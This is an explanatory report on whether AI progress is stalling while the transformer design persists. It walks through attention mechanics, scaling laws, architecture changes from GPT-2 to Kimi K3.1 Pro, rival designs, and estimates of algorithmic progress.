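# Does AI progress slow when the underlying architecture stays the same?

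## What does the claim say, and what is an architecture?

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network takes in numbers, passes them through many rounds of simple arithmetic and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word or the colours of an image. Part of that arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets through small corrections over many examples. The network's architecture is the plan that fixes which operations it applies and how they connect, and it stays the same throughout training.

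*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Nine years later, most leading AI models with published designs are still transformers, and engineers also use the architecture for images, video and robot control. Some people take its long use as a sign that AI is stagnating. Others reply that the same design has kept improving in every field where it has been adopted.

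### The stagnation argument

Few people state the argument in full. Laid out, it runs:

1. The basic design of leading AI models has not changed since 2017.
2. Large advances in AI need new designs.
3. So progress is slowing, or soon will.

Even insiders accept much of the claim that the design has not changed. Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, told a conference in October 2025 that the field was "concentrating on one architecture and just permuting it", VentureBeat reported. A writer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look that different. The later model does use other variants of attention and runs only part of its network for each token. Checking the claim requires the specifications that AI companies publish and a judgement about how many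 changed parts make a new design.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured this convergence in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over those words. The coefficient is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 when a few words account for nearly all the use. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. They argue that researchers must build the next breakthrough from ideas that the current one has not absorbed, and that a field uses up those ideas as it converges on the current one. However, the study measures only researchers' attention. Papers that put transformers to a hundred different uses would still share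 a vocabulary, and the data don't record how well any model performs.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim that large advances need new designs. Jones supports it with a historical example. Just before 2017, researchers were endlessly adjusting recurrent networks, then the favourite design for language, and the transformer made that work irrelevant. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting on an undiscovered architecture that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on the best recurrent network. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that larger models will lead to human-level AI, takes the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in it. The remark is weaker evidence than that, because Altman can be right that a much better design exists even if the present one can still produce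 large advances.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, lists the landmark discoveries that led to current language models. Two of them came after the transformer. Training on human feedback produced chatbots in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning before an answer followed in 2024. Both changed how developers train and run a model, and neither needed a new architecture. A defender of the stagnation argument can reply that these were smaller steps than the transformer was in 2017. Experiments that train old and new designs side by side can test that reply, as can the record of how much a fixed design gained from later training and from the move into images, video and robotics.

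Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the present design is close to its limits and a replacement is far off. Mathematical results on what transformers can compute bear on the first condition, and the history of how long new designs take bears on the second. The same blog post grants, for the sake of argument, that AI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts human-level AI in the distant future. On the limits of the present design, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, found little hard evidence that enlarging current models will stop working any time soon. The sceptics it describes are acting on a conviction about how intelligence works.

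### Five things that can change separately

Those sceptics also disagree among themselves about what is at fault. According to Transformer, some think the structure of a language model can never represent the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train it. Only the first complaint is about architecture. A finished model also depends on its weights, data, training method and scale, and developers can change any of these without changing the architecture.

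The weights change most often. A network that has just started training and produces gibberish has the same architecture as the fluent model it will become. Data matter almost as much. Vaswani and colleagues trained their design on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences to produce a translator, then trained a smaller version on about 40,000 newspaper sentences marked with their grammatical structure to produce a parser. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of changing the training method, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept its size but modernised the error measure, the procedure for adjusting weights, and the safeguards against memorising the examples, which cut the error rate by 60%.

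Scale covers the number of weights, the amount of data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the number and width of the layers mattered little when the number of weights was fixed. For example, the loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This report therefore counts the number and width of layers as scale, though they could also be counted as architecture, and does not treat a bigger transformer as a new architecture.

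A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these respects at once, which makes it hard to tell where an improvement came from and which side of the debate someone is on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, often appears among the critics of the present design. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects research to lead again. But his main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people, and the remedy he discusses at most length is a better training signal.

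### How a transformer works

When a language model reads "the dog barked", software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model handles. Here each word is one token, though a longer word may become several. The network looks up each token in a learned table and retrieves a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard model of 2017. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the next operation would otherwise ignore word order.

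That next operation is self-attention, by which each token takes in information from the others, weighted by computed relevance. The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query (roughly, what information would be useful at this position), a key (what kind of information the position offers) and a value (the information itself). With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of three tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

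softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key: multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Small invented numbers make this concrete. Let d be 4, and let the keys be (0, 0, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "barked". The query of "barked" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its products with the three keys are 0, 4 and 2, and division by √4 = 2 leaves 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the values are (1, 1), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the new vector for "barked" is

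0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) = (6.74, 2.54).

Two thirds of it come from "dog", which is what one would hope for in a verb that needs its subject. The network does the same for the other tokens at the same time:

| Token | Query | Share from "the" | Share from "dog" | Share from "barked" | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (3.67, 3.67) |
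| dog | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | (4.38, 4.38) |
| barked | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | (6.74, 2.54) |

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Without it, "dog" would receive 0.87 of the attention from "barked" instead of 0.67, and with longer vectors nearly all of the attention would go to the word with the largest score. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the network learns badly in that case, because small changes to the weights hardly affect the result. Their standard model runs eight of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices and d = 64, and joins the results.

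Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. In the 2017 model, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Each of these two operations has a residual connection, which means the network adds the operation's output to its input. If (5, 1) goes in and the operation computes (0.3, −0.2), the network passes on (5.3, 0.8). Each operation therefore only has to supply a correction, and the original signal survives many such operations. Self-attention and a feed-forward network together make one layer. The 2017 model used six layers to read the source sentence and six slightly more elaborate ones to write the translation, whereas the GPT models and most of their successors use a single stack of layers for both reading and writing.

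After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. The network should predict "dog" from "the", and "barked" from "the dog". The training program measures how far off the probabilities were and adjusts all the weights slightly. For this to work, no position may use information from later ones, so the network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. "Dog" would then divide its attention between "the" (0.27) and itself (0.73). To write text, the model draws a token from the final probabilities, appends it, and runs again.

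The layers between the lookup table at the bottom and the conversion to probabilities at the top can process any list of vectors, not only those that represent language. An engineer can cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, or do the same with blocks of video or the movements of a robot arm. Word order comes in only through the added position vectors, and other position vectors can mark rows and columns. The 2017 paper closes with a plan to try images, audio and video. The drawback of this generality is that the layers compare every token with every other, so 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons and 2,000 tokens require four million.

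### Why it displaced the LSTM

Before the transformer, the leading network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text and updates it one token at a time. The summary after token 500 depends on the summary after token 499, so the computer must process the tokens in order. A transformer's self-attention layers process all the positions of a training text at once. Engineers train networks on graphics chips that do thousands of calculations at the same time, and processing tokens in order leaves most of that capacity unused. Vaswani and colleagues trained their standard model in 12 hours on eight such chips, and it beat every previously published English–German system. This advantage applies to training, because a transformer also produces one token at a time when it generates text.

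Reading in order has a second drawback. In an LSTM, information from the first word must be preserved through every update in between to affect the thousandth, while self-attention connects the two directly. Kaplan and colleagues saw this effect when they trained both designs on the same data. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

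### Two ways to measure progress

Researchers usually compare designs in pretraining by their loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 3.0 means the right token typically got a probability of 5%, and a loss of 2.1 means about 12%.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training compute. For compute C, the basic form is

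L(C) = L∞ + a/C^α

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, a is a constant, and the exponent α says how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted transformers without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. On that curve, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would get to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but noted that it must flatten eventually, since nobody can predict human text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats such laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

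The compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement by the training compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is 4. On Kaplan's curve, a gain of 4 lowers the loss by only 7% at equal compute, which is why researchers prefer to measure the compute saved.

The gain from a new method can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is 4 at both 10²¹ and 10²³ operations, the new method needs a quarter of the compute at either scale. If f is 4 at 10²¹ and 20 at 10²³, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a laboratory that tests it only on small models will underrate it. In the paper's experiments, the step from LSTM to transformer was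 scale-dependent. Part of the progress measured since 2017 could therefore have come from running an old invention at a larger scale rather than from new inventions.

### Three meanings of "slowing"

People who say that AI is slowing may mean that models gain less each year, that they gain less from each unit of compute, or that fewer new kinds of ability appear. These can come apart, and scaling laws make it easy to see how. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With that growth, Kaplan's exponent and an unchanged design, a model that starts at a loss of 3.00 develops like this:

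| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Loss | Fall during the year | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 2.61 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The yearly gain hardly shrinks, but the gain per unit of compute falls by a factor of about nineteen. Users therefore see steady improvement even as whoever pays for the chips gets sharply diminishing returns. When Sutskever doubts, in Patel's interview, that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, he is talking about returns to compute. On the same curve, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 21%. Whether that counts as a transformation depends on what a model can do at the lower loss.

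Gains per unit of compute can also rise while the architecture stays nearly the same. The Epoch AI newsletter observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, though the architecture had barely changed. Its writer thinks better data is the most likely reason. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, the yearly gains from scale would end even though the scaling law had not changed.

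New kinds of ability don't closely track either measure. A model that goes from solving 40% of a set of programming tasks to 80% in a year has made a large gain without acquiring a new kind of ability. A transformer trained on robot movements can pick up a cup, which no language model could do before, even if loss on text stays the same. There is no agreed way to count kinds of ability, so this version of the claim is the hardest to test, but it is also the closest to what several prominent sceptics have in mind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that enlarging language models will not lead to human-level AI, and similar sceptics point to abilities they regard as missing altogether, such as learning from little experience. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after just over 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's robotaxi software has driven more than 200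 million miles and can still drive in circles. Neither falling loss on text nor a year of flat benchmark scores would settle whether the sceptics' objection is right.

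## How much has the transformer changed since 2017?

The Epoch AI newsletter's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 ends in December 2024. Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, extends the comparison to late 2026. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top together with Tencent's Hy4 in *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of models whose weights anyone can download.

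K3.1 Pro is a revision of Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change to its attention is in 24 of the 93 layers. The other design details below are K3's and come mostly from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | What the changes do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned vector added to each token | rotation of queries and keys | none | help with long inputs |
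| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | normalisation layers, plus queries and keys scaled to length 1 in 69 layers | steady training, save a little compute |
| Activation | GELU | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU | lower the loss slightly, steady training |
| Attention | full, in all 48 layers | full, with compressed keys and values, in all 61 layers | linear in 69 layers, sparse in 24 | save memory and compute |
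| Feed-forward part | one network per layer | 8 of 256 experts, plus 1 shared | 16 of 896 experts, plus 2 shared | save compute |
| Weights (used per token) | 1.5 billion (all) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | – |

Every row has changed at least once, but the changes differ greatly in size.

### Position, normalisation and activation

The 2017 model used fixed position vectors, while GPT-2 learned its vectors from data and had none for positions beyond 1,024. DeepSeek-V3 instead rotates part of each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 30° per position, and a query and a key pointed the same way before rotation. If the query is at position 5 and the key is at position 3, they end up 60° apart, which halves their dot product. The result is the same at positions 105 and 103, so the score depends on the distance between the two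 tokens, not on where they are in the text. Rotation doesn't save memory or compute, but it makes a trained model easier to extend to longer texts. Kimi K3 needs no position encoding because most of its layers process tokens in order.

Normalisation rescales vectors so that they don't grow or shrink too much over dozens of layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For (3, 1, −1, 5) the root mean square is 3, so RMSNorm gives (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). RMSNorm takes slightly less arithmetic and has about the same effect. Where the model normalises matters more. The 2017 model normalised after each residual addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises before each operation, which leaves the residual path undisturbed and makes deep networks easier to train.

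The activation is the simple function in the middle of the feed-forward network. In 2017 it set negative numbers to zero. GELU is a smooth version of that function. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers from the input and multiplies them, so one set controls how much of the other gets through. Kimi K3's activation belongs to the same family. In its launch post, Moonshot AI lists it among the changes that kept training stable at 2.8 trillion weights.

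Kimi K3 also alters the residual connections. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a layer near the top cannot separate out what a layer near the bottom computed. Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks and keeps a separate sum for each block. Each layer then takes a softmax-weighted mixture of these sums as its input, much as self-attention mixes tokens. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical account from the developers of software for running language models, reports an overhead below 4% in training and below 2% in use. Raschka notes that this is the only new component not meant to improve efficiency, and that it slightly lowers the loss.

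### Mixture of experts

In GPT-2, every token passes through every weight. A mixture of experts gives each layer many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Suppose a layer stores four experts but runs only the two with the highest scores, which halves the expert computation for each token. If the router scores them 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the layer runs the second and fourth experts and mixes their outputs in the proportions 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

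DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its weights for each token, and Kimi K3 uses 3.7%. A later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, uses about 3%, based on figures in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. This saves compute but not memory, since the next token may need any of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights and all of them must stay loaded. Training also gets harder, because a router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. To prevent this, Moonshot allocates tokens based on the distribution of the router's scores. Kimi K3 also compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it. According to SGLang, this halves both the number of weights in the experts and the traffic between chips.

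Mixture of experts is older than the transformer. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, had published a version for LSTMs earlier that year. The technique substantially changes the feed-forward half of each transformer layer but not the attention half. DeepSeek-V3, which uses it, still moves information between tokens with the 2017 self-attention formula.

### What attention costs, and sparse attention

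A model that writes text one token at a time needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, so it stores them. With ordinary attention and Kimi K3's dimensions, each layer would store 48 kilobytes per token (96 attention heads × 128 numbers × 2 for the key and value × 2 bytes), or about 4.5 terabytes over 93 layers and a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's variant, multi-head latent attention, stores one short vector per token and recovers the keys and values from it. According to SGLang, this takes 1.125 kilobytes per token in each layer, or 105 gigabytes for the same text. This cuts memory use fortyfold, but the model still has to compare each new token with every earlier one.

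DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the number of those comparisons. A lightweight component called the indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The layer then keeps the highest-scoring tokens and applies ordinary self-attention only to those. In the earlier example, "barked" divided its attention between "the" (0.090), "dog" (0.665) and itself (0.245). If the indexer keeps two tokens and drops "the", the shares become 0.731 and 0.269, and the new vector is (7.31, 2.69) instead of (6.74, 2.54). The result hardly changes because the dropped token contributed little. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro keeps at most 2,048 tokens, which is about 0.2% of the earlier tokens at the end of a million-token text.

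The model must still store every token, since one it ignores now may matter at the next step. The indexer also has to score every token, so its work still grows with the square of the length, although it takes less computation. Verdict, a technology news site, reports this objection from the chief technology officer of Subquadratic, a Miami company that says its own selection step avoids the problem. The data firm Appen found that Subquadratic's model retrieved information almost perfectly from 12 million tokens. But nobody has verified the company's claim about how the selection works, and the company has conceded that it did not train the model from scratch.

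### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention goes further and stores no individual tokens. Each layer keeps a fixed-size table, S, and updates it with every token. In the simplest version, the layer adds kvᵀ to S for a token with key k and value v, then reads out Sᵀq for a later token with query q. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

The trouble is that old entries never go away. SGLang gives the example of a text that first says Zhang San lives in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai. Both facts go into the table under nearly the same key, and a query for his home returns a blend of the two cities. In numbers, if one key receives the value 1 and then the value 4, the table returns 5. The delta rule repairs this. Before writing, the layer reads what the table already holds for the key, and then adds only a share β of the difference:

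Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β kₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one and the table returns 4. With β = 0.5, the table returns 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5. The model computes a new β for each token.

Unrelated facts still interfere with one another. If two keys of length 1 are 60° apart, reading one value also returns half of the other (cos 60° = 0.5). Only keys at right angles avoid this interference, and with 128 entries per key, as in Kimi K3, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, therefore also shrinks the old table before each update, by factors between 0 and 1 that it computes for each row. Because older tokens have faded more, the table also carries information about order.

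The layer is therefore a recurrent network. It resembles the LSTM, but its simpler update lets the training software process whole stretches of text in parallel. The 2017 paper became known for dropping recurrence, but most of the layers in a leading open-weight model now use it.

Cheaper layers have not replaced self-attention completely. Hybrid models keep some self-attention layers, often one in four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reportedly has this ratio, and Kimi K3's model card lists 69 linear layers and 24 self-attention layers, about the same ratio. SemiAnalysis found in K3's configuration file that every fourth layer up to layer 92 uses self-attention, as does layer 93. By SGLang's figures, the 24 self-attention layers store about 27 gigabytes for a million tokens, whereas 93 would store 105. The 69 linear layers add about 54 megabytes in total, regardless of the length of the text.

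Moonshot had tried the combination on a smaller model of 48 billion weights. Its technical report, *Kimi Linear*, describes the model as the first hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. According to the model card, at a million tokens it produced each token 6.3 times faster than a model with latent attention in every layer. Developers outside China are also trying to reduce the computation that attention requires, but not all of them use hybrids. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for instance, restricts attention to nearby tokens in some layers and applies it to the whole text in others.

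Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why some self-attention survives. A fixed-size summary can hold a limited number of bits, so a long enough list of unrelated facts will not fit in it. They trained a small recurrent network with a state of 64 numbers to retrieve exact items, and it failed 99.4% of the time. Adding one self-attention layer reduced the error to zero, but that layer also gave the network extra memory that grows with the input, so the comparison was not between equal budgets. In a harder test that combined retrieval with tracking a changing state, the hybrid succeeded in every training run and a purely recurrent network succeeded in one, which suggests that the recurrent network was less reliable on that task but still capable of it.

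### At what point is it a different architecture?

NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 gives the architecture type as "Transformer", and others use the word just as broadly. But Moonshot advertises the same model under the heading "New Architecture". According to hfviewer (2026), a site that charts the structure of published models, K3 is not a scaled-up version of its predecessor, K2.

Prediction markets on the future of transformers have had to define the term. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens, and it accepts linear attention as attention. K3 easily qualifies under that rule, but it would not if only softmax self-attention counted, because only 24 of its 93 layers use it. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* starts from multi-head self-attention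 and lists the modifications it permits, so whether a model qualifies depends on that list.

If the broad rule counts linear attention as a transformer, it is also hard to exclude state-space models, the transformer's best-known rivals. Chen and colleagues point to a mathematical result that places linear attention and state-space models in the same family.

The transformer's overall structure has survived since 2017. Its layers still alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately, and residual connections still join them. DeepSeek-V3 keeps the original mixing operation, while Kimi K3 keeps it in a quarter of its layers. In K3.1 Pro, none of the 93 layers performs the full 2017 operation once a text is longer than 2,048 tokens. If the operations define the architecture, K3.1 Pro has a different one from GPT-2. But developers arrived at it by replacing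 parts of the earlier design, mostly with more efficient ones, and a defender of the stagnation argument can fairly say that no single replacement compares with the step from the LSTM to the transformer.

### The challengers

State-space models do without self-attention. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best known, Mamba, in 2023. Each layer keeps a state h of fixed size and applies

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

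where x is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C set how much of the state to keep, write and read. If these were single numbers with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, an input of 1 followed by zeros would give outputs of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, a memory that fades. In Mamba the settings depend on the current token, so the network can hold on to an important word and let filler pass. Gu and Dao reported that a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers of twice its size and that Mamba generated text five times as fast. Its fixed state has the same weakness in exact recall as linear attention, however, and developers have often used Mamba layers inside hybrids. Jamba, a 2024 model from the Israeli company AI21, has one self-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

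Pathway, an AI company, presents its August 2026 model, BDH-CQ, as a more radical break. A conventional reasoning model works through a problem by writing out intermediate steps as text, and each step adds tokens that the model must store. BDH-CQ instead runs an internal array of numbers through the same computation a set number of times, feeding each output into the next pass. Adding passes increases the running time but not the memory used.

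The model has only 150 million weights and solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 test in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. Many models score far higher, but Pathway's argument is about cost. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, did slightly better at roughly 11 times the price. Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author of the 2017 paper, replicated the score and takes it as evidence that architecture as well as scale can drive progress in reasoning.

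The result is real, but it comes from one kind of puzzle. BDH-CQ is not a language model, and a small network can be cheap to run partly because it does so little else. GPT-5.6 Luna uses the same weights to solve the grid puzzles and to write prose and code. Pathway plans a version with 600 billion weights and a full language model, which would allow a direct comparison. So far, neither challenger to the transformer has shown that a network without self-attention can lead in language.

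### A wager on "transformer-like" models

The researcher Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, a fellow researcher who wrote a widely used guide to the transformer's code, that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The bet is at least four years old, since Potts (2022) listed it in the notes to *Podcast episode*, an October 2022 interview with Rush. In early December 2026 it is still open, and there is no sign that either researcher has conceded.

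Forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus favour Frankle, but by very different margins. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager, the probability was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On Metaculus's nearly identical *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), it rose from 90% in February 2025 to 98% that November. The wording cannot explain the higher probability on Metaculus, because "transformer models" is if anything narrower than the wager's "transformer-like". Both groups are small, with 19 forecasters on Metaculus, and both forecasts predate Kimi K3.

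The proposition has no rule for hybrids, a problem that a trader on Manifold raised using Jamba as the example. K3 makes the problem harder because it keeps the transformer's overall structure and some of its self-attention but does most of its mixing by other means. The most natural reading of "transformer-like" includes K3, and on that reading Frankle should win comfortably unless something like Mamba takes over within four weeks. His win would then be little evidence of whether the design had stayed the same. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer for a different reason, expecting research to shift from architecture to better reinforcement learning.

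There is a practical difficulty too. To settle the bet strictly, a judge would have to know how the leading models work.

### The closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the designs of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Outsiders do not know how many layers these models have, which kind of attention they use or whether they are hybrids. The companies have disclosed a little more about some older models. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer-style model in its 2023 report but withheld the rest of the architecture, and Google has described earlier Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers. Journalists routinely call the current models transformers too, which is probably right in the broad sense, but no published specification confirms it.

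In June 2026 Shazeer left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). His appointment shows that OpenAI is looking for something new, but not what architecture its products use.

This secrecy weakens the claim that the design is unchanged, because the published models set only a minimum for how far the architecture has moved, and the closed laboratories may have changed more in private. There is some reason to doubt that they are hiding a radical departure. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A hybrid made of published parts can therefore reach that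 level, so a secret architecture isn't necessary to explain the closed models' results. This inference is weaker for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after those tests.

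## How much of the progress in language models came from architecture?

New language models usually differ from their predecessors in several ways at once. Researchers have tried to separate the causes of progress by statistically analyzing the published results of past models and by running experiments that train old and new designs on the same text.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues made the best-known statistical estimate in 2024. They gathered results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of English text. About 230 of the models came with enough detail to use, 103 of them transformers and most of the rest recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Their starting point was a scaling law for a fixed design, in which the loss L depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

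L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum error, and the other two terms are the errors that come from a finite network and finite data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra weights and data, and that this effect grows at a constant rate. They multiplied N by e^(at) and D by e^(bt), where t is years since a reference date, and looked for the values of a and b that best fitted the results. If b is 0.69, for instance, one token in 2019 is as useful as two in 2018.

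Ho and colleagues tried different variants of their equation, and in the median result the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7.5 months. Nine years contain 14.4 such periods, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000, so on this estimate methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Later papers usually date the gain to 2012–2023, the span of the data. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. In another version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give 8.4 months, which would make the nine-year gain about 7,400-fold. They also warned that the 22,000-fold figure was a naive extrapolation, since no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

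To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues let the equation give transformers a lower loss than other networks with the same number of weights and amount of data. In the best fit, the compute-equivalent gain was 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. Because gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, and log 9.6 is about 23% of log 22,000. The other 77% would then come from smaller, steady improvements. They also checked whether this steady progress had slowed after the transformer appeared, and if anything it had sped up slightly. Taken at face value, that is strong evidence against the stagnation argument, because efficiency kept rising just as fast once the architecture had settled.

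But the equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result. Suppose a company with unusually good methods trains on less data because it can beat its rivals anyway. Its low loss makes data look less important than it is, so the fitted β is too small. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so the estimate comes out too high.

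One sign that something like this happened is that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the estimated yearly growth rate is nine times too high. Correcting it would cut the nine-year gain from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass, and he isn't sure of the direction of the bias. The companies with the best methods may also have the most data, which would make the estimate too low. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% under one pattern of selection and as 16.5% under the opposite one.

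Ho took the criticism seriously in the Epoch AI newsletter, where he also collected other estimates of progress in pretraining. The error bars on those estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures capability by test scores instead of loss, gives a similarly wide range and includes too few models to tell whether the gains depend on scale.

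### Undoing the improvements

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute and data each design gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced a newer component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They also tested the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into corrections of the weights, and the schedule that makes those corrections smaller over the course of training.

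| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GELU | 1.17 |
| rotated queries and keys | fixed position vectors | 1.44 |
| normalisation before each operation | normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| cosine schedule | older schedules | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |

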